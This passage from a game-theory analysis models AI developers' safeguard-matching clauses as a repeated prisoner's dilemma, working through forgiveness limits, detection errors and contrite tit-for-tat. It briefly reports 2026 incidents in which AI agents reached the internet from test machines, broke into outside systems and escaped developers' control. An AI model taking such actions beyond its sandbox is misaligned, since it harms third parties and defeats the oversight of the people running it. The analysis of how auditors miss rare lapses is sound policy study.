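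The lapses were also related. Irregular, a cybersecurity firm, was involved in incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*. In the simple model, errors are independent, but one supplier's mistake can put several developers below their declared safeguards in the same quarter.

### What outside checks can catch

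The most detailed public sources are the developers' own Risk Reports and system cards, which describe a model's tests and safeguards when it is released. As Williams and Freund point out, Anthropic's new reports still rely largely on the company's own account. Anthropic must obtain an outside review of a Risk Report if the report covers a model past the threshold for automated AI research and its redactions prevent readers from judging the conclusions. Anthropic's oversight trust can also request an outside review. Each year, a third party separately reviews whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether its safeguards worked.

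Independent safety ratings make companies easier to compare, but a rating based on published material misses whatever that material leaves out. Government institutes and other outside testers can examine a model directly, but their results apply only to the version they received and the period when they had access, and may reveal little about how the developer uses a model internally.

An evaluator embedded in the company could see more, including logs and internal monitoring. Anthropic has discussed a partial version of this with METR, an independent evaluation organisation. METR would review the July findings with access to all the transcripts and some access to the models.

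Even with full access, a reviewer can miss a rare lapse. Anthropic's three incidents came from six of the 141,006 test runs it examined. A reviewer who picked 1,000 of those runs at random would have had about a 4% chance of including at least one of the six, and one who picked 10,000 would have had about a 36% chance. A targeted search for internet access would have had a much better chance, but only if the reviewer had known to look for it.

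Governments can use legal powers to learn more than developers disclose voluntarily. In its complaint, California alleges that OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to the state, OpenAI had publicly disclosed fewer incidents, and outside researchers had also found fewer. These counts can't be used to estimate how often safeguard cuts go undetected, because losing control of an agent is not the same as cutting a safeguard.

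### Which mistake is more likely?

Nobody appears to have estimated how often observers wrongly suspect an AI developer of cutting its safeguards (α) or miss a real cut (β). To measure β, a researcher would need a list of real cuts that included undiscovered ones. Measuring α would require knowing how often observers had false suspicions, and companies rarely publish their suspicions.

There are still good reasons to expect more missed cuts than false alarms. Developers benefit from proving that they have kept their safeguards and from staying quiet when they have cut them. In the 2026 incidents, even those best placed to notice a lapse, who normally see more than a competitor would, often missed it. The two affected organisations that Anthropic reached had not detected the activity, Australian government systems had not detected the Medicare breach, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular had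 realised that the test machines were online.

Lapses can also become public late. All three incidents in the table began in the second quarter of 2026, and none was public before the third. A rival making decisions every quarter would have recorded each developer as keeping its safeguards in the quarter its lapse began. The sample is small, and some lapses come out sooner, as when OpenAI disclosed the July attack on Hugging Face in the same month. But the sample also excludes any lapse that is still secret.

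Under a clause that requires proof of good conduct, as Anthropic's matching commitment does, an observer can be more likely to suspect a rival that kept its safeguards (α) than to miss a real cut (β). Even when α is smaller than β, false alarms can outnumber correct ones. Suppose that rivals cut their safeguards in 5% of rounds, that α is 5% and that β is 50%. In 1,000 rounds, the observer would catch 25 of the 50 real cuts and raise about 48 false alarms in the other 950 rounds, so about two-thirds of its alarms would be false.

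### Shared signals and private judgements

The damage from a mistake depends partly on who knows about it. A shared signal is evidence, such as a published incident report or a regulator's finding, that both developers have seen and that each knows the other has seen. A private judgement is a conclusion only one of them knows about, perhaps based on a former employee's tip or its own reading of a redacted report.

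In the earlier example of endless alternation, A's mistake was private, so A's response looked to B like an unprovoked cut. If a public inspector had made the same mistake, B would have disputed the finding but understood why A responded, and could have decided not to retaliate.

A shared signal, such as an inspector's published findings, can help even if it is no more accurate than the developers' private judgments. Suppose both developers keep their safeguards and each privately judges the other with a 5% false alarm rate. If their errors are independent, at least one of them wrongly suspects the other in about 10% of rounds, and the suspected developer does not know it. An inspector with the same error rate would publish as many false findings, but each developer would know what the other had been told.

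Even when a policy is public, as Anthropic's rewritten one was, two rivals could disagree about whether it reduced the developer's safeguards. They would need a ruling from someone both accepted, or at least a public statement of what each had concluded. OpenAI's clause partly meets this need by requiring a public acknowledgement.

Knowledge of a slip can also start out private and become shared. In July, OpenAI apparently did not yet know about the Medicare breach. If a rival had found out and responded then, OpenAI could sincerely have thought the response was unprovoked. By 12 August OpenAI knew, but its rivals could not read about it until late September. Irregular says it notified the affected laboratories in late July, according to Eastern Eye's *How did Google’s Gemini end up hacking three real companies?*, about seven weeks before Google publicly confirmed the Gemini incidents. A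 developer can show contrition only if it knows it was at fault, but it can be generous without settling who was to blame.

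## How much can a clause forgive before cutting safeguards pays?

Generous tit-for-tat is tit-for-tat with a forgiveness probability q above zero. The forgiveness limit is the largest q for which a rival does no better by cutting safeguards than by keeping them. Finding it means comparing what the rival gains now by cutting with what it will probably lose in the next round. The comparison is simplest for two developers that make no mistakes and value the future as much as the present.

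### One cut in three

Suppose A follows generous tit-for-tat and the points are 5, 3, 1 and 0, as in the opening example. A's next move depends only on B's last one, so B does best by following one of three plans, which are to always keep its safeguards, always cut them, or alternate between the two.

If B always keeps, it earns 3 points a round. If B always cuts, A keeps with probability q and cuts otherwise, so B averages 5q + (1 − q), or 1 + 4q, which is more than 3 once q exceeds 1/2. If B alternates, it earns 5 each time it cuts, because A keeps after a round in which B kept. In the next round B keeps, and it earns 3 if A forgives the cut and 0 if A cuts in response. B therefore averages (5 + 3q)/2 over the two rounds, which is more than 3 once q exceeds 1/3. The limit on q is 1/3 because alternating becomes better than always keeping at a lower q than always cutting does.

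With the conventional letters for the payoffs, q may not exceed the smaller of these two values:

- 1 − (T − R)/(R − S), which compares the gain from a single cut with the loss from a single response. Here it is 1 − 2/3 = 1/3.
- (R − P)/(T − P), which compares the benefit of steady cooperation with the benefit of steady exploitation. Here it is 2/4 = 1/2.

Molander arrived at one-third in the 1980s, by trial and error according to Discover's *Forgiveness Math*. The mathematicians Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund later found the same value. The figure is an average, and A should not let B know in advance which cuts it will overlook, since B could then cut only in those rounds.

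The one-third limit depends on the points assigned to each outcome. If the temptation were 4 instead of 5, the limit would double to 2/3, and if it were 5.5, the limit would fall to 1/6. A developer therefore has to know how much its rival stands to gain from cutting safeguards to work out how much it can forgive.

### A game with a single ratio

Sigmund (2010), in *The Calculus of Selfishness*, mostly uses a simpler version of the dilemma, in which a player who helps gives up c and the other player gains a larger amount, b. For safeguards, c is what a developer saves in staff time, computing and delay by cutting them for one round. b is what a developer loses when the other one cuts for a round, for example in customers, in market position, or through its share of the added danger. If both keep their safeguards, each earns b − c. If both cut, each earns nothing. If only one cuts, it earns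 b and the other earns −c.

The game is additive, which means that cutting saves c whatever the other side does. The original points are not additive, since a cut gains 2 points against a rival that keeps its safeguards and only 1 against a rival that cuts. In the additive game, both of the values above reduce to 1 − c/b, so they depend only on the temptation ratio c/b. In Sigmund's example, a gift costs the giver 5 dollars and is worth 15 to the recipient, so the ratio is 1/3 and a player can forgive two cuts in three. If the gift were worth only 6 dollars, the player could forgive one in six.

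Additivity also lets us value each of B's moves separately. When B keeps, it gives up c now and raises by D the chance that A keeps in the next round. A's keeping is worth b to B. B's move has no effect beyond that round, because A's choice in the round after next depends on what B does in the meantime. Each keep is therefore worth δbD − c to B, where δ is the weight of the next round. B should keep if this is positive and cut if it is negative. Sigmund derives the same condition, with the probability of another round in place of δ.

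### What errors take away

When A observes its rival without error, D is 1 − q, because A always keeps its safeguards if the rival kept its own, and keeps them with probability q if the rival cut. Observation errors reduce D by making A less likely to keep its safeguards in the first case and more likely to keep them in the second.

After B has kept, A judges correctly with probability 1 − α and keeps. With probability α it raises a false alarm, and then keeps only if it forgives. A's overall chance of keeping is therefore P = 1 − α(1 − q). (From here on, P stands for this probability and not for the punishment payoff, which is zero in the additive game.)

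After B cuts its safeguards, A misses the cut with probability β and keeps its own. With probability 1 − β, A notices the cut and keeps its safeguards only if it forgives, which it does with probability q. A's overall chance of keeping its safeguards is therefore Q = β + (1 − β)q.

The difference between them, P − Q, works out at (1 − α − β)(1 − q). Keeping therefore pays for B as long as

δ(1 − α − β)(1 − q) ≥ c/b,

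and the forgiveness limit is

q = 1 − c/[bδ(1 − α − β)].

Suppose the temptation ratio is 0.4, the next round counts for 95% as much as the present one, A raises a false alarm in 10% of the rounds when B keeps its safeguards, and A misses 20% of B's cuts. The table introduces these assumptions one at a time, then shows the effect of worse detection.

| What the calculation includes | Forgiveness limit |
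|---|---|
| Temptation ratio of 0.4 only | 0.60 |
| … and a continuation weight of 0.95 | 0.58 |
| … and a false alarm rate of 10% | 0.53 |
| … and a missed-cut rate of 20% | 0.40 |
| The same with a missed-cut rate of 40% | 0.16 |
| The same with a missed-cut rate of 50% | None |

In the last row, even strict tit-for-tat fails to deter B from cutting. A cut raises the chance of a response by only 40 percentage points, so B's expected loss after discounting is 0.38b, slightly less than the 0.4b it saves by cutting. Once A misses more than about 48% of cuts, no level of forgiveness is low enough to deter B. Responding several rounds late would lower the limit on forgiveness further.

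B benefits equally from an unanswered cut whether A missed it or forgave it. At the limit of 0.40, A lets 52 of every 100 cuts pass, 20 because it did not see them and 32 on purpose. The more cuts A misses, the fewer it can forgive, so a developer with poor information about its rival has to improve its detection before it can forgive cuts without making them worthwhile for the rival. Missed cuts are probably common among AI developers. With the 5% false alarm rate and 50% missed-cut rate from the earlier example of false alarms outnumbering correct ones, the limit would be only about 0.06.

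The two error rates enter the formula only through their sum, so reducing false alarms raises the limit on forgiveness as much as an equal reduction in missed cuts. Trading one error for an equal amount of the other leaves the limit unchanged. This matters for clauses such as OpenAI's, which requires rigorous confirmation before the company may respond. Suppose such a standard reduced false alarms from 10% to 1% but raised missed cuts from 20% to 55%. The limit would fall from 0.40 to about 0.04. The standard of proof would already provide nearly all the forgiveness the clause could allow, and almost any further discretion to overlook confirmed cuts would make cutting profitable.

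Slips have a smaller effect. Sigmund allows for errors of execution, in which a player means to help and fails. If A slips in 5% of the rounds in which it means to keep its safeguards, it rewards B's good conduct a little less often, and the limit in the example falls from 0.40 to 0.37.

### What forgiveness gains

The same two probabilities show how much forgiveness helps when both developers follow the rule. Let s be the share of rounds in which each keeps its safeguards in the long run. A developer keeps with probability P after the other has kept, which happens in a share s of rounds, and with probability Q after the other has cut, which happens in the rest. So s = Ps + Q(1 − s), which gives

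s = Q/(1 − P + Q).

The next table applies the formulas to the example, with b at 10 points and c at 4, so each developer would earn 6 points a round if both always kept their safeguards. These figures are calculated, not taken from a published study, and the error rates used are only illustrative.

| q | Chance of a keep after a keep (P) | Chance of a keep after a cut (Q) | Share of rounds kept | Points per round for each | Value to a rival of keeping once |
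|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 20% | 67% | 4.0 | 2.7 |
| 0.2 | 92% | 36% | 82% | 4.9 | 1.3 |
| 0.4 | 94% | 52% | 90% | 5.4 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 96% | 68% | 94% if both follow the rule | 5.7 if both follow the rule | −1.3 |

Two strict developers operate below their declared safeguards in a third of rounds, although neither wants to cut first. Forgiving one observed cut in five reduces that share by almost half. Forgiving two in five lowers it by a further 8 percentage points, about half as much as the first step. Forgiving three in five would lower it further if both developers followed the rule, but neither would have a reason to, because each could earn more by cutting.

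Forgiveness helps more where false alarms are the main problem. If the two error rates in the example were swapped, to 20% false alarms and 10% missed cuts, the limit would stay at 0.40. But strict developers would keep their safeguards only 33% of the time, and forgiveness of 0.4 would raise this to 79%. Requiring rivals to prove their good conduct, as Anthropic's matching commitment does, tends to produce false alarms.

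Better detection alone leaves two strict developers worse off, but it can help if they also forgive more. If A and B in the example caught every cut but still raised false alarms 10% of the time, the forgiveness limit would rise to 0.53, and two developers forgiving at that rate would keep their safeguards 92% of the time. A regulator or auditor that makes cuts easier to detect therefore does the most good if developers also become more forgiving.

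A developer can gain by becoming more forgiving even if its rival does not. If A adopts q = 0.4 while B stays strict, A keeps its safeguards in about 86% of rounds and B in about 80%, compared with 67% each when both are strict. A's average rises from 4.0 to about 4.6 points. B's rises more, to about 5.4, because A forgives B's mistaken responses but B does not forgive A's. A may therefore hesitate if it cares about staying ahead of B.

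### Why a developer should stay below the limit

At the limit, a rival has no reason to prefer keeping its safeguards to cutting them, because Sigmund shows that every strategy earns the same amount against a player with this degree of generosity. A small error in the estimate of c/b then decides which the rival will do.

The rival's behaviour would change abruptly, because each move in the additive game has the same value in every round, so a rival that gains from one cut gains from all of them. *Response to Partial Tit-for-Tat Strategies* reaches this result for a player that copies its opponent's last move only some of the time. An opponent that knows this and cannot influence the player's strategy should cooperate on every move if the copying probability is above a certain threshold, and defect on every move below it.

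Suppose that A estimates the ratio at 0.4 and sets q at 0.40, but the true ratio for B is 0.45. The limit on q is then 0.32, so B does best by cutting its safeguards in every round. A would keep its own safeguards 52% of the time and get nothing in return, losing about 2.1 points a round instead of gaining the 5.4 or so it expected. If A had set q at 0.2, B would have had reason to keep its safeguards at any ratio up to about 0.53. Compared with q = 0.40, A would get about half a point a round less if its original estimate was right, but about seven points more if the ratio was 0.45.

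An error of this size is easy to make. A developer can work out part of what its own safeguards cost, such as the extra computing that OpenAI's monitoring requires, but the calculation depends on the rival's costs. It also depends on the harm the rival would suffer from a response, which includes lost business and a share of a risk that experts dispute. The error rates are just as uncertain. If A missed 30% of cuts instead of 20%, the limit would be 0.30 even with the right temptation ratio.

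A developer's judgement of one rival can also affect its judgement of another. In *Crosstalk in concurrent repeated games impedes direct reciprocity* (2018), Reiter, Hilbe and colleagues studied players who take part in several games at once and sometimes respond to one partner as though it were another. In one simulation, they placed one player that always defected among 24 conditional cooperators on a grid. Defection spread to the whole group when the others used tit-for-tat, but when they forgave one defection in three, only the defector's neighbours did noticeably worse.

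Crosstalk thus makes forgiveness more necessary, but it also reduces the amount that is safe. Reiter and colleagues found that the most generous rule able to resist a lone defector became stricter as crosstalk increased and as each player had more partners. In groups of 16, players who forgave one defection in three outscored a defector at crosstalk rates up to 85% when each dealt with two neighbours, but only up to 41% when everyone dealt with everyone else. The leading AI developers all compete with one another, so their situation is closer to the second arrangement, though with far fewer players. A company that has just caught one competitor cutting safeguards may well be quicker to suspect the others.

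They also distinguished the most generous rule that is still safe from the most robust one, which gives cooperators the largest advantage over a defector. Without crosstalk, the most robust rule was strict tit-for-tat. With crosstalk, it was somewhat generous, but its q was still at most about 0.1, compared with a safe maximum of around two-thirds without crosstalk. This comparison considers only how well a group withstands a player that always defects, not the ordinary mistakes between honest players that make generosity worthwhile. Still, it suggests that a developer mainly worried about rivals deliberately cutting safeguards should stay well below the safe maximum.

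### Who would want to carry out the response?

Staying below the limit creates another difficulty. If A responds firmly enough to make keeping safeguards worthwhile for B, and B follows the same rule, then B's responses make keeping safeguards worthwhile for A in every round, including those in which A has just judged that B cut its safeguards.

Suppose that both use q = 0.2 in the example and A observes a cut. Under the rule, A responds with a probability of 80%. Responding gains A 4 points but lowers the chance that B keeps its safeguards in the next round by 56 percentage points, which loses A about 5.3 points after discounting. A would therefore be 1.3 points better off if it did not respond. This is true whether or not B really cut, because B's next move depends on what it thinks A did, not on who was to blame. Sigmund makes the same observation about ordinary tit-for-tat. After a single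 defection by the other side, a player facing tit-for-tat would do best to cooperate, although its own rule requires it to defect.

B can work this out too. If B expects A to overlook every cut because responding would leave A worse off, B will treat q as 1 and cut. A's threat deters B only if B believes A will carry it out even against A's own immediate interest. At the limit, A loses nothing by responding, but the threat no longer gives B a reason to keep its safeguards.

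A binding clause can solve this problem by taking the decision away from the developer when it would prefer to be lenient. The clause would have to state what the developer will do and set a trigger that someone else can check, and breaking it would have to be worse for the developer than responding. A board that enforces the policy, a contract, or a strong interest in a reputation for consistency might make the clause binding. Neither OpenAI's clause nor Anthropic's is binding in this way, because both leave the company free to forgive everything.

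It may be reasonable for them to keep that freedom. A binding clause would sometimes force a developer to lower its safeguards when it would rather keep them, and at the example's error rates it would do so after 8% of the rounds in which the rival had done nothing wrong. Many people would find this hard to accept in a safety policy. But the difficulty arises only if the rival also matches. Against a rival whose conduct never depends on A's, a cut by A saves 4 points and provokes nothing, so A doesn't need a binding clause to make it respond, but it does need some other reason not to cut all the time.

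### How generosity won in a simulation

In a simulation published in *Nature* in 1992, Nowak and Sigmund instead tested generosity in a population of simple strategies that did not reason about each other. Each strategy consisted of two probabilities, one of cooperating after the other player cooperated and one of cooperating after it defected. They drew 99 strategies at random and added one that was almost tit-for-tat, with probabilities of 99% and 1%. All 100 began with equal shares of the population. The strategies played the repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 points, and those that scored well increased their share in the next generation.

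For about 100 generations, the strategy closest to constant defection took over by exploiting the more trusting ones. Once few of these were left to exploit, the near-copy of tit-for-tat, which had barely survived, began to spread, and the defectors died out. But the near-copy did not keep its lead, because its players lost points by retaliating against each other's errors. After roughly 300 generations, a more generous strategy had replaced it, the one in the sample closest to always returning cooperation and forgiving a third of defections.

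The strict strategy was necessary for this outcome. Nowak and Sigmund told Discover that their first trial runs favoured generosity only because a faulty random number generator produced too many strategies similar to tit-for-tat. After Nowak corrected it, defectors won every time for about two weeks, until the two researchers made as little as 1% of the population tit-for-tat players. Generous strategies gave too much away to overcome a population of defectors on their own, but they could take over once strict strategies had removed the advantage of defecting.

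Sigmund's later analysis explains the order of events by the same condition. If the strategies already in the population respond firmly enough to make cooperation the better choice, any newcomer that cooperates slightly more will do better and spread. Otherwise, newcomers that cooperate less will spread. A population of strict players therefore becomes steadily more generous until it reaches the limit, where the advantage of cooperating more disappears. Sigmund calls tit-for-tat "a pivot, rather than a target" of this process.

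The simulation is weak evidence that AI developers should be strict until rivals have learned that cutting safeguards brings a response, and more generous afterwards. It is weak because there are only a handful of leading developers, they can think ahead, and a company that does badly usually changes its policy instead of disappearing. The result also depends on the sample of strategies. Sigmund told Discover that such a stable ending occurs only when the range of possible strategies is limited.

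### How generosity can wear away

Even within that limited range, later work found that generosity may not last. When everyone cooperates, players that always cooperate do as well as generous ones because there are no defections to answer, so their numbers can grow by chance. If mistakes occur and the other players respond firmly, those that always cooperate do slightly better because they never set off a round of retaliation. Behavior looks the same as this happens, but fewer and fewer players would respond to a defection. Eventually a defector appears and spreads because almost no one retaliates.

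Tkadlec, Hilbe and Nowak (2023), in *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity*, simulated this cycle in a population of 100 with three strategies: constant defection, constant cooperation, and generous tit-for-tat with a forgiveness probability of 0.1. The temptation ratio was high, at 0.7. When players tried a new strategy at random at most about 0.4% of the time, almost everyone defected almost all the time. When they did so between about 2.5% and 6% of the time, they cooperated in roughly 90% of their interactions.

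Random experiments helped because they kept producing a few defectors. While some defectors remain, a player that sometimes retaliates loses less to them than one that never does, so generous tit-for-tat keeps its advantage over unconditional cooperation. Sigmund describes the same effect in a model with strict reciprocators, where a cooperative population is safe only if defectors try to invade it often enough. Long periods without defection are dangerous because the ability to retaliate can disappear while no one needs it.

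Neill (2001), in *Optimality Under Noise*, proposes a different protection for a version of the game in which players take turns. He argues that a successful strategy must cooperate with its own kind, resist defectors, and also exploit players that cooperate unconditionally, so that they cannot gradually replace it. Generous tit-for-tat fails the last test because it has no way to exploit unconditional cooperators. For AI developers, this protection would be worse than the problem it solves, because a developer would have to cut its own safeguards when facing rivals that had promised to keep theirs whatever happened.

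Among companies, the drift would happen through disuse. If a developer never has reason to respond to a rival's cut, its staff may come to see the clause as a formality, and a later revision may weaken or drop it without much resistance. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has publicly used its clause. This could be because no rival has given them cause to act or because they are no longer willing to, and a rival considering a cut can find out which only by trying.

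## Can a developer that slips by mistake stop the retaliation by accepting one response?

A developer that cuts its safeguards by mistake can end the retaliation quickly by restoring them, letting its rival respond once, and not answering that response. The economist Robert Sugden proposed a rule of this kind in 1986, which game theorists now call contrite tit-for-tat. Unlike generous tit-for-tat, which leaves some cuts unanswered, it doesn't weaken the deterrent against deliberate cuts. But it works only if the developer at fault knows that it is at fault.

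### Good and bad standing

The rule gives each player a standing, good or bad, which depends on whether it had a reason for its last cut. Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund (1997), in *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition*, set out the rule in a form that comes down to three steps:

1. Both developers start in good standing.
2. In each round, a developer cuts if it is in good standing and its rival is in bad standing. Otherwise it keeps.
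3. After the round, a developer that kept is in good standing. One that cut is in good standing only if it already was before the round and its rival was not. Any other cut puts it in bad standing.

A developer can therefore respond to an unprovoked cut without giving its rival a new grievance, and a developer in bad standing can recover by keeping for one round. *Co-operation and limited rationality*, a text from the United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization, says the rule is equivalent to ordinary tit-for-tat if nobody makes a mistake. The two differ only after a player has cut by mistake, when Sugden's rule requires that player to keep in the next two rounds, whatever the other does in the first of them.

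Boerlijst and colleagues point out that a player cannot always work out standing from a fixed number of past moves. If A and B have been cutting safeguards in turn for years, only the one that cut first is ever in bad standing, and that cut may predate the record. A developer that looked only at the last four quarters could blame the wrong side, so a developer using a contrite clause needs to keep track of which cuts were justified as they happen.

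### One slip, one response

Suppose that B's staff forget a required test before a release in round 1, and that both developers learn of it before round 2.

| Round | A | B | Points (A, B) | Standing afterwards (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | keeps | cuts by mistake | 0, 5 | good, bad |
| 2 | cuts in response | keeps | 5, 0 | good, good |
| 3 | keeps | keeps | 3, 3 | good, good |

Each developer earns 5 points over the first two rounds instead of 6, and both keep their safeguards from the third round on. Under tit-for-tat, B would have answered A's response by cutting safeguards in round 3, and the two would have continued to take turns cutting.

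Contrite developers do much better than strict tit-for-tat players if slips are common. If each developer slips in 5% of the rounds in which it means to keep its safeguards, and both always see what happened, two contrite developers average about 2.9 points each per round. Two strict tit-for-tat players would eventually both cut in every round, earning 1 point each per round, because slips only turn keeps into cuts.

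If both developers slip in the same round, no response is needed, because both are then in bad standing and both keep their safeguards in the next round. Under strict tit-for-tat, they would answer each other's cuts indefinitely. This could matter for AI developers that share a supplier, as the incidents involving Irregular suggest.

A developer gets only part of the benefit if it alone adopts contrition. If A is contrite and B uses ordinary tit-for-tat, each of A's slips leads to only one response. But when B slips and A responds, B retaliates, A treats that as a new offence, and the two begin retaliating in turn.

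### Why neither side gains by breaking the rule

Under contrite tit-for-tat, A answers every unprovoked cut it sees instead of forgiving some, so a rival considering a deliberate cut faces the same calculation as under strict tit-for-tat. With the usual points, a cut leaves the rival worse off if the continuation weight δ is above 2/3. In the additive game without errors of observation, contrite tit-for-tat deters cuts up to a temptation ratio equal to δ, or 0.95 in the earlier example. Forgiving two cuts in five would lower that limit to 0.57.

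Contrition also makes the response more believable than it is under generous tit-for-tat. A contrite rival won't retaliate against a justified response, so A gains 2 points by responding and loses nothing afterwards.

B could refuse the response and cut again in round 2. It would earn 1 point in that round instead of 0, but it would still be in bad standing, so A would respond again in round 3, when B could otherwise have earned 3 points. B gains by refusing only if δ is below 1/3.

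So when δ is high enough, each player does best by following the rule, whatever has happened before, provided the other follows it too. Boyd (1989), in *Mistakes Allow Evolutionary Stability in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, showed that if there is always some chance of a mistake, a rule with a strict version of this property can be evolutionarily stable, meaning that no other rule can spread in a population that already uses it.

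The mistakes help because they keep the response in use. Players that always cooperate can drift in among generous players, but among contrite ones they give up 2 points every time a partner slips. However, Boyd found that constant defection is stable in the same sense. His result gives reason to expect contrition to last once developers have adopted it, but not to expect them to adopt it.

Boerlijst and colleagues tested whether a rule was stable by checking, from every possible combination of moves and standings, whether a player would earn more by departing from it. Contrite tit-for-tat passed for any prisoner's dilemma payoffs, as long as the game was likely enough to continue and errors of execution were rare. Ordinary tit-for-tat never passed, because a player that has just suffered a cut does better by overlooking it.

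They also simulated populations that began with constant defectors and in which new strategies appeared at random. Contrite tit-for-tat or close variants of it took over in 79 of 100 runs when the temptation payoff was 5.5 points, and in 71 when it was 3.5. They took over in every run of a version where players took turns to move. That version resembles the AI industry in one respect, since developers release models at different times and can see some of what a rival has done before deciding. But in all these simulations the players agreed on who was in good standing, which is much harder to assume for AI developers.

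### When both developers think they are in the right

Suppose instead that both developers keep their safeguards in round 1 and A wrongly concludes that B cut.

| Round | A | B | Points (A, B) | What A believes | What B believes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | keeps | keeps | 3, 3 | B cut without cause | Both kept |
| 2 | cuts | keeps | 5, 0 | A's cut was justified | A cut without cause |
| 3 | keeps | cuts | 0, 5 | B cut without cause | B's cut was justified |
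| 4 | cuts | keeps | 5, 0 | A's cut was justified | A cut without cause |

Neither developer believes that it is in bad standing, so neither accepts a response without retaliating, and the retaliation keeps alternating between them as it does under tit-for-tat. Boerlijst and colleagues describe the same sequence and conclude that contrite tit-for-tat is not immune to errors of perception.

Contrition makes no difference if the only errors are errors of observation. A developer that cuts safeguards only in response to a cut it has observed always considers itself in good standing, so it responds to every cut it observes, as it would under tit-for-tat, and loses just as much in the long run.

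Herrera and Kydd (2024) studied this problem in relations between states in *Don't Look Back in Anger*. They describe players using contrite tit-for-tat as quick to apologise but also as demanding apologies, which a rival that thinks it is innocent will not give. In their computer tournament, players earned 5 points a round for mutual cooperation and 2 for mutual defection, with a 10% chance of each kind of error. Contrite tit-for-tat averaged only 2.17 points against itself. Players never mistook a defection for cooperation, so such mistakes could not help them return to cooperation.

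Herrera and Kydd designed a rule to resume cooperation without settling who was to blame. It cooperates again after two rounds of mutual defection, or after a round in which it gained by defecting followed by one in which it lost because the other side defected. The rule averaged 3.89 against itself.

One example of the rule is relations between the United States and China after the Chinese army crushed the Tiananmen protests in 1989. The American government saw an unprovoked attack on peaceful demonstrators, while Chinese leaders saw a Western attempt to overthrow them. The United States imposed sanctions, then gradually dropped them in the 1990s although neither side had apologised. The case was chosen to fit the argument, so it is weak evidence that the strategy works generally, but it shows that cooperation can return without contrition.

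Developers could have a similar dispute even if they agreed on all the facts. One might count a break-in during a misconfigured test as a cut in safeguards, while the other might see it as a supplier's error that doesn't count. They would have to agree on what counts as a cut before contrition could begin.

A slip that a developer hasn't noticed causes the same trouble as a false alarm, because the developer still considers itself in good standing. OpenAI, for example, didn't notice its Medicare breach at first. Boyd and Mathew's *Arbitration Supports Reciprocity When There Are Frequent Perception Errors* (2021) models this kind of mistake, in which a player defects but believes it has cooperated.

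Under the proposed solution, a player that sees an unjustified defection asks a third-party arbiter whether it happened, and both players use the ruling to decide who is in bad standing. If the arbiter finds no violation, the accuser goes into bad standing instead and has to accept one response. Even a wrong ruling restores cooperation after one response, because both players act on the same version of events.

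The arbiter still has to be right fairly often, or players would gain by defecting or by ignoring its rulings. Boyd and Mathew find that when cooperating gives the other player a benefit (b) three times what the cooperator gives up (c), an accuracy of 75% to 80% is generally enough, but random rulings are not. When errors are rare, they put the required accuracy at roughly b/(b + c), or about 71% at a temptation ratio of 0.4. An outside evaluator with access to a developer's logs might well be that accurate about serious incidents, but would find it harder to rule on vague terms such as "comparable safeguards".

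Boerlijst and colleagues propose a remedy that needs no arbiter, a variant of win-stay, lose-shift that they call Prudent Pavlov. It corrects errors of both execution and perception, and each player has to track only the reasons for its own cuts, not the rival's. After a single mistake, however, both players cut for two rounds before they resume cooperation, which for AI developers would mean two rounds of reduced safeguards on both sides.

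### What a contrite clause would need

The developer that slipped would have to admit publicly what lapsed and for how long, so that its rivals all count the same developer as being in bad standing. It would then have to restore its safeguards in a way others can check. In the model, keeping the safeguards in place for one round is enough to recover good standing, but a rival that can't see the restoration has no reason to stop responding. The developer would also have to promise not to treat the response as a fresh offence, provided the response stays within stated limits on how long it lasts and how far it goes.

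The rival's clause has to match this promise by ending the response on time. Under OpenAI's marginal-risk clause, a competitor that had admitted and repaired a slip could not tell how long OpenAI's response would last. The clause also has no exception for a competitor that lowered its safeguards in response to OpenAI's own slip.

The companies' conduct in summer 2026 had some of these features. Anthropic promptly admitted its three incidents. OpenAI promptly admitted the Hugging Face attack but was slow to admit the Medicare breach.

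OpenAI also went beyond restoring its previous safeguards. Maundrill reports that after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused some work in which its models could run code or reach the internet, then added stricter isolation and continuous security testing. In mid-August, its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, was still on hold. Work on its Astra model would resume only as it moved to the stricter security arrangements.

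Rivals could not easily check most of this, because they had only OpenAI's word for the pauses and the new controls. Neither company appears to have promised to tolerate a response from its competitors.

Neither company is publicly known to have used its clause over the other's lapses, so these events did not test whether admitting and fixing a lapse would have ended a round of retaliation. A competitor could, however, have reduced its own monitoring in response without leaving a public trace.

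### Deliberate cuts passed off as slips

A developer could cut its safeguards on purpose and then call the cut a slip, but this fails against contrite tit-for-tat in its original form, because the rival responds the same way whatever the reason for the cut. In the example where a developer gains 4 points from a cut and loses 10 from a response, one that cuts for a single round and then apologises still ends up worse off.

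A developer can gain by cutting safeguards and admitting it later if the lapse goes unnoticed for long enough. If it cut for three rounds before admitting it, it would gain about 11.4 points after discounting and lose only about 8.6 from a single response in the fourth round. The response therefore has to grow with the length of the lapse, which is another reason for an admission to include dates.

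It can also work if rivals withhold their response in return for an apology. They may well want to, since responding means lowering their own safeguards too. The developer that slipped would then have to accept some other penalty, such as a delayed release or a payment fixed in advance. Herrera and Kydd mention a similar device from economic models of trade agreements, an escape clause that lets a state break the rules when it needs to, provided it accepts a penalty.

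The penalty has to be high enough to make a deliberate cut unprofitable but low enough for an honest developer to admit a mistake. In the example, it must exceed the 4 points that a cut saves. A developer that slipped by mistake will compare the penalty with what it expects to lose by saying nothing. If its rival detects 80% of cuts and responds to each, that loss averages 7.6 points after discounting, so any penalty between 4 and 7.6 points meets both conditions. If the rival detects only 40%, the average loss is 3.8 points, and no penalty can deter false apologies and still encourage honest ones.

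OpenAI's pauses were losses of this general kind, since they took time from a company in close competition. But OpenAI set their length itself and presented them as safety measures rather than as penalties for a lapse. A pause also does little to set back a developer that had little to run in those weeks, as the commenter on Anthropic's training delay suspected. Rivals could rely on a pause as a penalty only if the clause set its length beforehand and someone outside the company confirmed that the work had stopped.

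## How does win-stay, lose-shift compare with generosity and contrition?

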